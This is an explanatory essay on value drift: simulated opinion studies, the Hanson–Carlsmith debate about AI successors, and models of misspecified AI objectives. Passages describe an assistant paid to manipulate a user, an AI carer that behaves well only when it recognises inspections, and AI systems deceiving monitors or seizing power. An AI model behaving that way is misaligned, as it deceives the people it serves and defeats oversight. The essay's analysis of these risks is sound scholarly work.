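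A more basic difficulty is that adaptive alignment needs a measure of how far a user's values are from those that suit her environment. The model simply supplies this number. It also judges values by how well they suit the environment. If a society began to strip a minority of its rights, a user who went on objecting would count as maladapted, and an adaptive assistant would do less to reinforce her old values just when they mattered most. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't tell harmful change from useful change and that a strong anchor could sometimes protect people.

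In the model, communities could also lose their differences. Suppose values of +1 suit one group and −1 suit another. If people copy their friends much more than they learn from experience, and the groups mix, both end up near 0, which suits neither. Assistants that all promote values chosen by their developers have a similar effect, even when people don't copy each other much. Hanson's worry about too little variety among cultures would then apply to the assistants as well.

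None of this shows that real assistants slow changes in people's values. The model's settings are assumptions, and a step could stand for a day or a year. The model also has no births or deaths, so it leaves out the change that comes from children growing up with different values from their parents, as they did after contraception spread.

### Simulated people

Qiu and colleagues simulated people with language models instead of equations. They gave 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, opinions on a question from an online debating forum. Another copy, playing an expert, summarised everyone's opinions and announced the result, and the 100 copies then revised their opinions. On all four questions tested, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, they started out split around 0.5 and ended up around 0.9.

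The feedback loop alone does not explain that result. Averaging opinions that balance around 0.5 and feeding the average back should leave the group near 0.5. Something in the language model itself, such as a preference for one answer, probably caused the rest of the shift. The simulated people also had instructions to consult the expert and received no new evidence from anywhere else.

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built a larger simulated society from the profiles of 1,238 respondents to the World Values Survey. Three language models played these characters in 3,895 conversations about subjects such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. Each character took part in about six conversations and kept a summary of the earlier ones. Another language model then judged what values the characters had expressed.

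| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters who expressed their assigned values at the start | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Characters whose values later drifted | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Share with traditional, security-minded values at the end (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |
| Share with moderate values at the end (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |

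Few characters drifted, yet the society ended up with a very different mix of values from the one intended, because most of the distortion was there from the start. More than half the characters never expressed their assigned values clearly, and their later conversations mostly preserved the error. When Atif and colleagues removed details such as age, religion and country from the descriptions, leaving only the values, GPT-4o got 71 per cent of a smaller set of characters right, which suggests that the personal details had interfered with how it expressed the values.

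The study is good evidence of how badly language models can impersonate people, but it provides very little evidence about how people change, because no humans took part in the conversations. Events outside a conversation can also change people's minds, as when a farmer reconsiders water limits after her well runs dry. The low rates of drift resemble psychologists' finding that people's values are fairly stable, but a language model could produce the same figures just by being consistent. Another language model did the judging, so some of the apparent distortion may come from the judge.

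### Learning, manipulation and stagnation

Suppose a woman believes that children should look after their elderly parents at home. Her father has dementia, and she asks an AI assistant what to do.

In one version, the assistant explains accurately how people with his condition fare at home and in care, and asks what he would have wanted. She decides on a care home. She may have the same values as before and have changed her mind only about what is good for him. Or she may now give her own life more weight than she did before, which is a change in values. Either way, the change is learning if she would stand by the decision after checking the facts and hearing the case against it.

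In another version, a care company pays to have the assistant exaggerate the dangers of keeping her father at home. She makes the same decision and feels just as sure of it. This is manipulation, because her decision depends on her not knowing what the assistant was doing. It would still be manipulation if the care home suited her father very well.

In a third version, the assistant remembers how strongly she feels about duty and treats every question as one about how to cope at home. Two years later, she believes what she always did, though nobody has lied to her. But if her friends would have persuaded her to reconsider, and she would have endorsed the change, the assistant has made her values stagnate by preventing it. If she had considered the alternatives and still wanted him at home, her values would be just as stable and nothing would be wrong.

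All three verdicts rest on reflective endorsement because we can't distinguish the cases by the user's own satisfaction. The people who discussed moral scenarios found the manipulative chatbot no less likeable than the neutral one. In the policy experiments, true and false claims persuaded people about equally well, so a participant who learned something from a true claim would have moved about as far on the scale as one who was misled by an invented statistic.

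Stagnation is the hardest of the three to study, because there is no change to measure. Researchers would have to know what people would have come to value without the assistant. To find out, Qiu and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen volunteers a browser extension that alters what their chatbot writes. Some volunteers' chatbots could echo their views for a year while others' regularly raised objections, and everyone could answer the World Values Survey's questions before and after. The difference between the groups would come much closer to measuring a frozen value than a count of the topics people type about.

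## Hanson and Carlsmith on AI descendants with different values

People who worry about how chatbots affect their users assume that humans will keep running the world. If AI systems end up making most of the decisions instead, their values will shape the future. Robin Hanson thinks this should trouble us no more than having human descendants, whose values will also differ greatly from ours. Joe Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right about how much our human descendants' values will differ, we have been worrying too little about those descendants.

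### A future that was never aligned

Hanson made the argument in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had persuaded many people to take advanced AI seriously. It has three premises:

- Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
- Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
- Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

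Hanson concluded that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it has the values its makers would want it to have, and Hanson pointed out that human descendants were never going to meet that standard.

The growth premise extends a long trend. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz's paraphrase of Hanson's recorded conversations about AI, Hanson says that 20,000 years ago the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years, that a few centuries ago it doubled every 1,000 years, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. A fiftyfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to under four months. If culture kept pace, people would live through five centuries of change, at today's rate, in a decade.

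At that speed, people with the old values would still be alive when the new ones took over. Most Victorians who would have hated the sexual revolution died before it came, but people in Hanson's future would have to live alongside successors with alien values and more power. In *AI is Acceleration*, a February 2026 post, he observes that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and eventually became strong enough to win most conflicts with them. Ancestors made great sacrifices for them anyway. He expects AI systems to follow the same pattern and thinks that preventing it would require powers over descendants that no generation has ever had.

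Culture can change, but values haven't followed the economy closely, so fifty times as much growth wouldn't necessarily bring fifty times as much moral change. Norms about women that arose from plough farming outlasted the plough by generations, and attitudes to homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong moved further apart while incomes in both doubled.

Hanson's later work also undercuts the third premise. He now expects a shrinking population to bring innovation to a halt, and in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he estimates that a bit over half a century's worth of progress, at past rates, remains. Growth would continue only if human-level AI or "ems" (software emulations of human brains) arrived first. So he now expects that, without digital minds, there would be a long decline in which groups like the Amish inherit the world. Their values would also differ from ours, so his conclusion still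 holds, but the frighteningly fast change would come from digital minds.

### The charge of othering

Hanson thinks most of the fear of AI is explained by "othering", which means treating a group's members as alien and threatening, and denying them the trust that insiders give one another. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, written after he recorded conversations with people of many different opinions, he proposed that the best single predictor of someone's view of AI risk is how strongly they side with humans over AI.

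Hanson's evidence is that certain beliefs go together. People who worry about AI tend to think that human values have a stable core, that past changes in values mostly came from good reasons, and that goodwill keeps people peaceful. They also tend to expect AI systems to be selfish, deceptive and good at conspiring. Hanson finds this clustering hard to explain without partiality. It reminds him of people who favour their own race or nation and think worse of outsiders' abilities and motives.

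But one shared premise could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks that training makes an AI system act like a decent person without giving it a decent person's values will expect it to be more deceptive, to change further once it has power, and to obey the law only while it has to. Hanson's answers are just as consistent in the other direction. He suspects that being on the autistic spectrum makes him more tolerant of strange minds, but adds that this doesn't obviously make him wrong, and his opponents can say the same about their partiality.

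He also has an evolutionary explanation. Selection rewarded people who backed their own faction against rivals, and the instinct now responds to anything unfamiliar. He thinks it misfires here because creating AI is an expansion into new territory, like settling other planets. An instinct to keep everyone on Earth would do nothing for anyone's genes, since all the genes are on Earth already. In the same way, new kinds of mind add to civilisation without taking anything from the old kinds. The comparison works only while the new minds don't compete with people for resources. Settlers on Mars wouldn't use Earth's farmland, but AI systems use land and electricity that people also want.

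Hanson renewed his argument in *Beware Othering AIs* (25 September 2026). He writes that people who fear AI treat it as a barbarian that will eventually kill us unless we enslave it first, and treat humans as a special exception. He answers that whatever makes humans special is in their culture, which we are now giving to AI systems much as we give it to children. Like children, AI systems may need discipline while they are young, but they can eventually be free. He notes that Americans who opposed freeing slaves often predicted, wrongly, that the freed slaves would kill them all. He also warns that people treated as barbarians may start to behave like barbarians for a time.

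The history is accurate but incomplete, because the slaveholders had plenty of evidence against their own prediction. Many of them trusted enslaved women to raise their children. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems far more capable than people, and one of Hanson's readers objected that children, unlike AI, can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. Hanson's warning about mistreatment is more convincing. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argued that we shouldn't enslave AI systems that could resent it, because they might revolt. He added that freeing them would cost little, because they would be so easy to copy that the market would pay them barely enough to keep running.

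### Carlsmith's reply

In January 2024, Carlsmith restated Hanson's charge as an argument in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be likelier to kill people, seize property and overthrow governments, and likelier to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards our own group.

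The argument depends on the second step. Carlsmith first points out that the people Hanson has in mind aren't driven by hostility to silicon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, is willing to care about the happiness of a conscious machine. He adds that fear of difference isn't always a vice. If Bob differs from you by liking murder, you have good reason to keep him from getting power. Campaigns against racism usually appeal to something that people of all races share, and they leave other distinctions in place, such as the one between eating apples and eating babies.

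Hanson defends the second step in two ways, first by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people fear. He expects companies to build them for jobs roughly like those humans do, test them in unusual situations and bear most of the cost when they misbehave. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AI systems that fit into the economy to AI systems with values like ours. Two AI carers in a nursing home would do the same work on most days even if one wanted the residents to be comfortable and the other wanted good inspection reports. If the second were clever enough to recognise an inspection, they would do the same work on those days too. Hanson says that people can also be deceptive and that we manage by monitoring them. But we monitor people with a fair idea of what they are likely to want, because we are people ourselves.

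Hanson relies more on law than on values. In Quillette, he writes that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property, and that the main thing stopping them is fear of punishment and disapproval rather than kindness. They would also have reason to fear that one successful seizure would lead to others in which they were the victims.

That last fear could also restrain AI systems, since each generation might expect a more capable one to follow. The other protections apply less easily to AIs. Workers have retired parents and expect to retire themselves, whereas no AI system will grow old and become human. Carlsmith objects that Hanson assumes laws protecting humans will still bind when AIs hold most of the hard power. Police and courts deter a robbery only if they would side with the victim and could win.

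A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on this point, arguing that clever people don't band together against everyone else, even though they might win, because they have little in common besides being clever. AI systems may be just as divided, and any that learned of a plot could expose it. Another reader replied that the result could be the same for us without a plot, since humans have wiped out many large animals without agreeing to do it.

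Hanson's second defense of the step is that future humans will be less like us than people assume. Carlsmith finds this more interesting and grants it for the sake of argument. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until our descendants resembled paperclippers, imaginary agents that care only about making as many paperclips as possible. The world they made would be worthless to us. Anyone who wants the future to be good would then have a reason to worry about human descendants too, and to try to influence what they will value. Hanson instead treats the comparison as a reason to worry less about AI, but the danger from human descendants wouldn't make AI any less dangerous.

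Hanson's appeal to history makes this problem worse. He wants us to let values change as past generations did, but he denies that those changes came mainly from reasoning. Carlsmith asks whether Aristotle would approve of our values on reflection, and if Hanson is right about how values changed, Aristotle might well not. If we still follow past generations, we should expect a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it.

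Hanson's best answer is about the harm that control can do. He thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes that made the modern world if they had seen the future in advance, and that we owe much of our progress to their ignorance. He gives nuclear power as an example of a change that people pictured vividly and stopped. In Lantz's paraphrase, he fears a civilisation that forbids its members to leave the solar system, because it could never control distant colonies, and then slowly decays. He would rather have descendants who fill a million galaxies and seem very weird to us.

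This is a serious reason not to set up a world authority over values. But it doesn't show how good the weird descendants would be, and a million galaxies of paperclips would be no better than one solar system with people in it. Hanson told Katja Grace, one of the people he debated, that paperclippers are a cartoonish extreme that no evolutionary process would produce. He may be right, but this again relies on a claim about what AI systems will be like.

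### Choosing who will exist and changing someone who does

Hanson often describes alignment as brainwashing. Carlsmith distinguishes between choosing which values a new being will have and changing the values of one that already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclip maximizer. You push the boulder aside so that it hits another button and creates Bill, who thinks that some acts are wrong whatever their results. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Rewiring an existing Sally to think like Bill would be closer to brainwashing.

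By this distinction, much of what people do to influence the values of distant generations doesn't wrong anyone in the way brainwashing does. For example, a couple who move to a more tolerant country before having children aren't tampering with anyone's mind, and the person who would have grown up in the other country can't complain because that person doesn't exist.

But in a footnote, Carlsmith concedes that present methods of training AI don't look like creating a mind from scratch and raise much more serious worries about brainwashing. Developers usually first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it many habits and leanings, and then train it further to strengthen some of these and remove others. If the model can already be wronged after the first stage, the second is closer to rewiring Sally than to choosing Bill. People disagree about whether any model can be wronged.

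Parents also shape minds that already exist. We don't call it brainwashing when they teach a four-year-old not to hit, partly because she will later be able to question the lesson and will probably still agree with it. We would if they made her unable to question it. The same standard could apply to AI systems. It would permit much of the training that Hanson objects to, but it would count against making a system so devoted to us that, as he puts it, it wouldn't even think of defying us.

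### Whether partiality needs a defence

Even if Hanson is right that people side with humans for no further reason, some philosophers have argued that they don't need one. In "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death, Bernard Williams denied that favouring humans is like racism. Racists seldom gave "he's white" as their whole reason for favouring someone, and instead falsely claimed that other races were stupid or dangerous. But "she's a human being", he argued, works as a reason by itself, without any claim that humans are clever. He also rejected the idea that we ought to judge from the universe's point of view, because the universe doesn't have one.

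Williams imagined aliens who are fair-minded, benevolent and well informed about us, and who conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without human beings. A person convinced by their reasoning might offer to help them. Williams thought the fitting response was to ask which side that person was on. Peter Singer objected that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to make doubters look like traitors.

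Singer's objection is strong if loyalty is supposed to settle every question, but it has less force against someone who only declines to take part in her own replacement. Williams's argument doesn't address the concern of a person whose main fear is value drift, because it supports standing by humans as humans, including descendants with hideous values. It would justify treating human and AI descendants differently, which Hanson calls arbitrary, but it gives us no reason to expect a good future from the humans we favour.

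G. A. Cohen defended a different kind of attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), arguing that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. A museum shouldn't burn a good painting to make room for a slightly finer one. Cohen was fond of an old pencil eraser, worn down by decades of use, and wouldn't have wanted a new one in its place. The painting is valuable in itself, while the eraser mattered because of its history with him, and humanity can matter to us in both ways. Cohen, a socialist, didn't think injustice deserved preserving, so his argument doesn't support a planter who wants to keep slavery.

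On this view, a world that replaced people with happier machines would lose something even if it contained more happiness. But the argument is for protecting what exists now, so it counts heavily against replacing humanity within a decade and much less against a change of values over twenty generations, in which everyone lives out their life. If AI systems come to have value of their own, the argument will apply to them as well.

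Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) bears more directly on the question of who inherits the future. Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be distressed and would find that many of their activities had lost their point, because much of what we value depends on other people carrying on after us. Whether AI successors could take those people's place depends on the activity. A cancer researcher would find little comfort in successors without bodies, but a historian might be content with any readers who cared about the past. Hanson expects AI successors to care about it. In Lantz's account, he told Grace that ChatGPT already cares about Star Trek versus Star Wars, and she answered that it could briefly pretend to. He replied that its descendants really will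 care, and that AI systems will continue the argument between Plato and Aristotle for ever.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar used a related idea in *Humanity's End* (2010) to oppose radical human enhancement. He argued that our values are anchored in who we are, so we have no reason to want powers that would turn us into something else. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still rejects this argument against gradual, democratically chosen enhancement, but he now thinks it is a strong argument against building completely alien machine minds. He agrees with Agar that even a benevolent power would rule us if we couldn't understand it. Hughes's distinction depends on how the change happens and who consents to it, since enhanced humans could end up just as strange as the machines.

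Much of what Hanson calls partiality needs none of these defences. Someone who values kindness wants the future to contain kindness, whoever practises it. She might prefer a kind AI system to cruel human descendants, which would show no loyalty to her species, and still dread an AI that cares only about paperclips. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is another of Hanson's opponents, said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He isn't insisting on the values of his own time or country, but he is still very worried about AI.

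According to Lantz, Hanson replies that nobody can say what they want to preserve. You may accept the loss of a favourite song if people still like hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still like music, and the loss of music if they still enjoy something difficult and skilful. Hanson sees no principle that tells you where to stop. This makes it hard to list what the future must contain. But a person can care about something at several levels at once, regret a loss at each level, and regret larger losses more. She can know that a universe of paperclips would lose far too much without knowing exactly which losses are acceptable.

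### Which AI systems would be good successors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He wrote that a universe run by AI systems could turn out well either because the systems shared our preferences or because they flourished on their own terms, so that we could be happy for them even though they wanted different things. He called the second kind good successors, and thought that working out which systems qualify was an important and neglected problem.

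His question is awkward for both sides. Someone who relies on Williams has to explain why the flourishing of another kind of mind should count for so little, and Hanson has to explain why the AI systems we build would flourish in any sense that matters. Christiano thought that people who welcome whatever AI descendants choose to do are picturing children, and suggested that picturing corporations would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe, pursuing its own strange version of profit, and it's far from obvious that this would be valuable.

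The example also tests Hanson's claim that AI systems are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he defines a thing's descendants as whatever it causes to exist that resembles it, including in the tendency to cause more of the same. DNA is only one way to pass on this resemblance. By this definition, kicking one pebble into another creates descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging inherit many of our features, need our help, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

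An automated PepsiCo would do well on some of these counts. It would inherit our languages, accounting and contract law, and it would spread, but it would have nothing we'd be glad to see continue. People who fear AI also expect it to fail Hanson's condition about harming other descendants. Calling AI systems descendants doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to care about them. Selection made us love our children, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, but it doesn't follow that we should love everything that fits a broader definition of "descendant".

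Christiano sketched a partial test based on reciprocity, which favours AI systems that would have made room for beings like us if they had been in our position. The test doesn't require a system to share our tastes, and it would exclude many ruthless systems. It would be hard to apply to a system that knew about it. Our sympathy is no better guide, since developers can build a system to arouse sympathy whether or not it feels anything.

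In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) thinks that misplaced sympathy is already a danger. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If only the total amount of happiness counts, replacing humans with happier machines is a gain, and Cohen's reason to keep what we already have is irrelevant. But even someone who accepts this view has reason to wait. People who first build AI systems that do what they want could still decide later to let a successor replace them, whereas a mistaken handover might be irreversible.

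### Fearing drift while welcoming AI heirs

Hanson is alarmed that human culture is drifting, yet calm about leaving the world to AI systems whose values will change even faster. Both positions can follow from a single standard, adaptiveness. He objects to cultural drift because it makes cultures maladaptive. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, The Trajectory's interview about which minds deserve to steer the future after humanity, he makes adaptiveness his first requirement. If AI systems would adapt better than we do, they are preferable by that standard.

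In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he works through the conditions that he thinks cultural evolution needs:

| Condition | What Hanson expects for digital minds |
|---|---|
| Variety among cultures | Uncertain: cheap communication merges cultures, but groups may handle the move to digital life differently |
| Selection among them | Much stronger than for humans today |
| Change in the environment | Much faster, with an economy that doubles every few months or less |
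| Change from within | Similar to ours, if they inherit our admiration for cultural activists |

Only selection clearly improves. Hanson expects stronger selection because digital minds can multiply faster than the economy. Suppose the economy doubles every three months and the number of minds doubles every month. After three months, eight times as many workers share twice the output, so each has a quarter as much as before. Wages soon fall to the bare cost of running a mind, and cultures that waste resources die out, as they once did among poor peasants.

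*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* adds the hope that people who resist letting capitalism control more of human life will let it control the lives of AI systems, which they seem more willing to do. Hanson fears that we could prevent this by loving AI systems so much that we shield them from competition, or by hating them so much that we force them to keep human culture. He therefore sees alignment as a drawback, because an AI system bound to human values would drift along with them.

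Readers complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. A culture can be good at spreading, or at helping its members have children, and an AI system can be good at earning money for its owner. These kinds of success can conflict, and on Hanson's own evidence they already do, since rich capitalist countries have very low birth rates. One reader asked why we would want AI cultures to adapt when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson has pointed out that farmers didn't exterminate all foragers, but the foragers who survived mostly lived on land that farmers couldn't reach or didn't want.

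Hanson once asked Mowshowitz whether he wanted future people to have the features that suit their environment or just the features he liked. The question is also difficult for Hanson, because he fears that the Amish would abandon open inquiry, yet selection among AI systems living at subsistence would keep it only if it helped them survive. He still has some reason to prefer AI heirs, since they would start with nearly all of today's culture, while a strict sect has already rejected much of it. But after the first generation, the strong selection that is supposed to cure drift would begin removing whatever parts of that culture didn't help, and with an economy doubling every few months, it could do so within a human lifetime.

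His theory of drift also suggests a difference between humans and AI systems that his argument about othering leaves out. If foragers' habits return whenever selection weakens, as he believes, human nature must pull culture back towards certain ways of living. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, however, he doubts that any fixed human core will limit future change much. The two claims are compatible if technology eventually alters human nature. Until then, human nature limits how far our human descendants can drift from us, whereas an AI system would have a similar limit only if its developers had managed to build one in.

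Hanson doesn't simply endorse whatever wins, so adaptiveness can't be his only standard. He wants humans to keep their property, and hopes they can live off their investments if AI systems take over the work. He also writes that we should let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without them, even if the digital minds do so sooner. A paperclipper or an automated PepsiCo would exceed that limit unless humans left to themselves would have ended up wanting much the same thing.

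## How much is lost when a future lacks one human value

Hanson doubts that anyone can say which losses would matter, but Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a test case in 2009. In *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a future run by a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.

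Yudkowsky describes two similar cases. A mind that wants the feelings of love and discovery, but doesn't care whether they're real, would feel that it had found the perfect lover when it had found no one. A mind that places no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that this is possible. He concludes that human values are fragile, meaning that losing one can leave a future with almost nothing of worth, but he doesn't claim this about every value.

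Yudkowsky accepts a good deal of value drift, provided that something descended from our own standards guides it. He would be glad of a galactic civilisation whose members had pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks the future must keep a chain of inheritance from human morals and "metamorals", the standards people use to revise their morals.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored as humans do, because exploring is useful only up to a point. Someone who will eat a thousand dinners in a town, and wants only the tastiest, might try forty restaurants and then go to the best one 960 times. Human boredom makes people want variety even when they have nothing more to find out, and he thinks evolution could easily have left it out. Hanson asked him whether this meant the universe had been terribly lucky to produce values like ours. Yudkowsky replied that we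 call the result lucky by the standards evolution gave us.

### What happens to a good that the goal leaves out

An AI system could reduce whatever its goal leaves out, not merely neglect it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to explain why. In the model, a person cares about several goods, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. She gives a robot a goal that mentions only some of the goods, and the robot changes the world until it can't score any higher. While an omitted good is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score. If the robot ever reaches its best score, every omitted good must therefore be at its minimum.

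The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of the system is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. The next table applies this rule to an invented starting point.

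| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The incomplete goal works well at first, which would encourage designers who check the results early. Later, the system becomes worse than it was at the start.

In this case, the damage is limited because nothing falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough. The welfare of hens is one such good. A farm that maximises egg production crowds its birds to save space, and it can keep doing so long after their lives have become worse than nothing.

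The proof assumes that giving up some of any good always frees resources for the others, but real goods often support one another. A factory owner who cares only about output will still protect workers' health to the extent that sick workers produce less. An omitted good can therefore survive as a means, but only as far as it is useful. The model also assumes that the person's own values never change, so it measures every loss by their present values.

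One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to make the robot keep every omitted good at its present level. This prevents the loss, but in the example it would also prevent any improvement, because revenue can rise only if diversity or well-being falls. It would also be hard to do with goods that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep revising the goal. At the start, revenue and engagement are the goods most worth increasing. Once all four goods are at 5, they are equally worth increasing, and the designers should stop. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result alongside other work on limiting how hard a system optimises.

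### Adding goods and multiplying them

The loss from omitting a good also depends on how the goods combine. Suppose an AI system divides ten units of resources among five goods, and each good is worth the square root of the amount it receives. An even split gives each good two units, for a total value of 5 × √2 = 7.07. If the system's goal leaves out one good, the other four get 2.5 units each, for a total of 4 × √2.5 = 6.32, which is 11 per cent less.

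Now suppose that the five scores multiply instead of adding. The even split is worth 5.66, and leaving out one good makes the whole future worthless, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The next table adds a system that includes all five goods but gives one of them half its proper weight. (In the multiplying case, the weight is an exponent.)

| What the system aims at | Value if goods add | Value if goods multiply |
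|---|---|---|
| All five goods, correctly weighted | 7.07 | 5.66 |
| All five, with one at half weight | 6.90 | 5.21 |
| Four of the five | 6.32 | 0 |
| One of the five | 3.16 | 0 |

If the goods add, even a system that cares about only one of them delivers 45 per cent of what was possible. If they multiply, omitting a good leaves nothing of value, but halving its weight loses only 8 per cent. "Slightly wrong values" can mean omitting a good or giving it too little weight, and the results are very different. Carlsmith repeats a related point Katja Grace has made about Yudkowsky's examples, that a mind without boredom, or without any interest in reality, differs from us in a very particular way.

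Some human values seem to act as multipliers. Consciousness is the most plausible example, since pleasure and friendship presumably need somebody to experience them. Others look like items in a sum. People who lose their sense of smell lose something they cared about, but they still have music and their friends. Boredom is harder to classify. Yudkowsky treats it as a multiplier, so that the millionth replay of a wonderful afternoon adds nothing. Someone who thinks each replay is as good as the first for the mind having it would say that little has been lost.

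### Why a great future might be a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the value of a whole civilisation may be more like a product than a sum. They assign extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as an even gamble between extinction and that best future. They call any future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

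Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a future that sounds better than that. A hundred billion people live very happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They argue that this future could still have missed most of what was possible. It might be far too small, if more happy lives make the world better. It might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much like most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Or its people might all be nearly identical, which would be a great loss if diversity matters.

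Often no choice is safe on every reasonable view. If people own digital minds as they now own software, they may be committing a huge injustice. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber human voters and take control of society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.

To show how such flaws could combine, they model a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034. Only one future in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. A future that scores 0.95 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth only 0.04, even though its average score is 0.77.

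The results depend heavily on the model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model doesn't let factors go below zero, although we can easily imagine futures worse than nothing. It also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether freedom and privacy, say, should count as one or two. The factors may not be independent either, since a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably do well in other respects. If all five factors always had the same score, the average value would be 1/6, more than five times as high as with independent factors.

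Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which moral views make a mostly great future hard to reach, and call such views fussy. On one such view, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources well used. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If the best use of a star's energy is also thousands of times better than a typical good use, even a civilisation that used every galaxy would fall far short unless it put nearly all its resources to that best use.

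Whether an upper limit on value makes a view less fussy depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value still grows almost in proportion to resources, so the view is as fussy as it would be without the limit.

If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose ten solar systems of happy people bring value almost to its upper limit, and ten of miserable people bring it almost to an equally distant lower limit. Now suppose a civilisation has a million solar systems, all happy except ten. If we apply the limits to happiness and misery separately and then add the results, the ten miserable ones cancel out nearly all the good done by the rest. If we subtract the misery from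 the happiness before applying the limit, they hardly matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a great future is easy to achieve only on the second kind of view, which they find implausible.

The proportional view has a serious problem of its own. It implies that we should give up the certainty of those hundred billion happy lives in our solar system for a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 99.999 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the view.

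Even if very few possible futures are great, people might still reach one. *Convergence and Compromise* compares great futures to aeroplanes. Hardly any way of shaping metal produces a machine that flies, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. A future that falls short of greatness also needn't be bleak. As a contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observes, our own world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible without being hollow. Yudkowsky's repeated afternoon is supposed to be worth almost nothing in itself, which is a much stronger claim than saying that something far better was possible.

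If only a narrow range of possible futures would be great, there is reason to worry about keeping present values as well as about losing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with grave moral faults, such as slavery, and that often even the victims didn't see these faults as wrong. Present values probably contain such faults too, so a civilisation that preserved those values perfectly might fall far short by the standard of moral truth, and perhaps also by that of reflective endorsement.

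### Distrusting other people, and one's later self

Yudkowsky contrasts human values with those of machines, but people's values also differ from one another. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks what follows if the argument also applies to differences between people. "Atheism" here means a refusal to trust any mind with power over the future. Yudkowsky refuses to trust alien minds but has some faith in human ones, while the deeper atheist doesn't trust human minds either.

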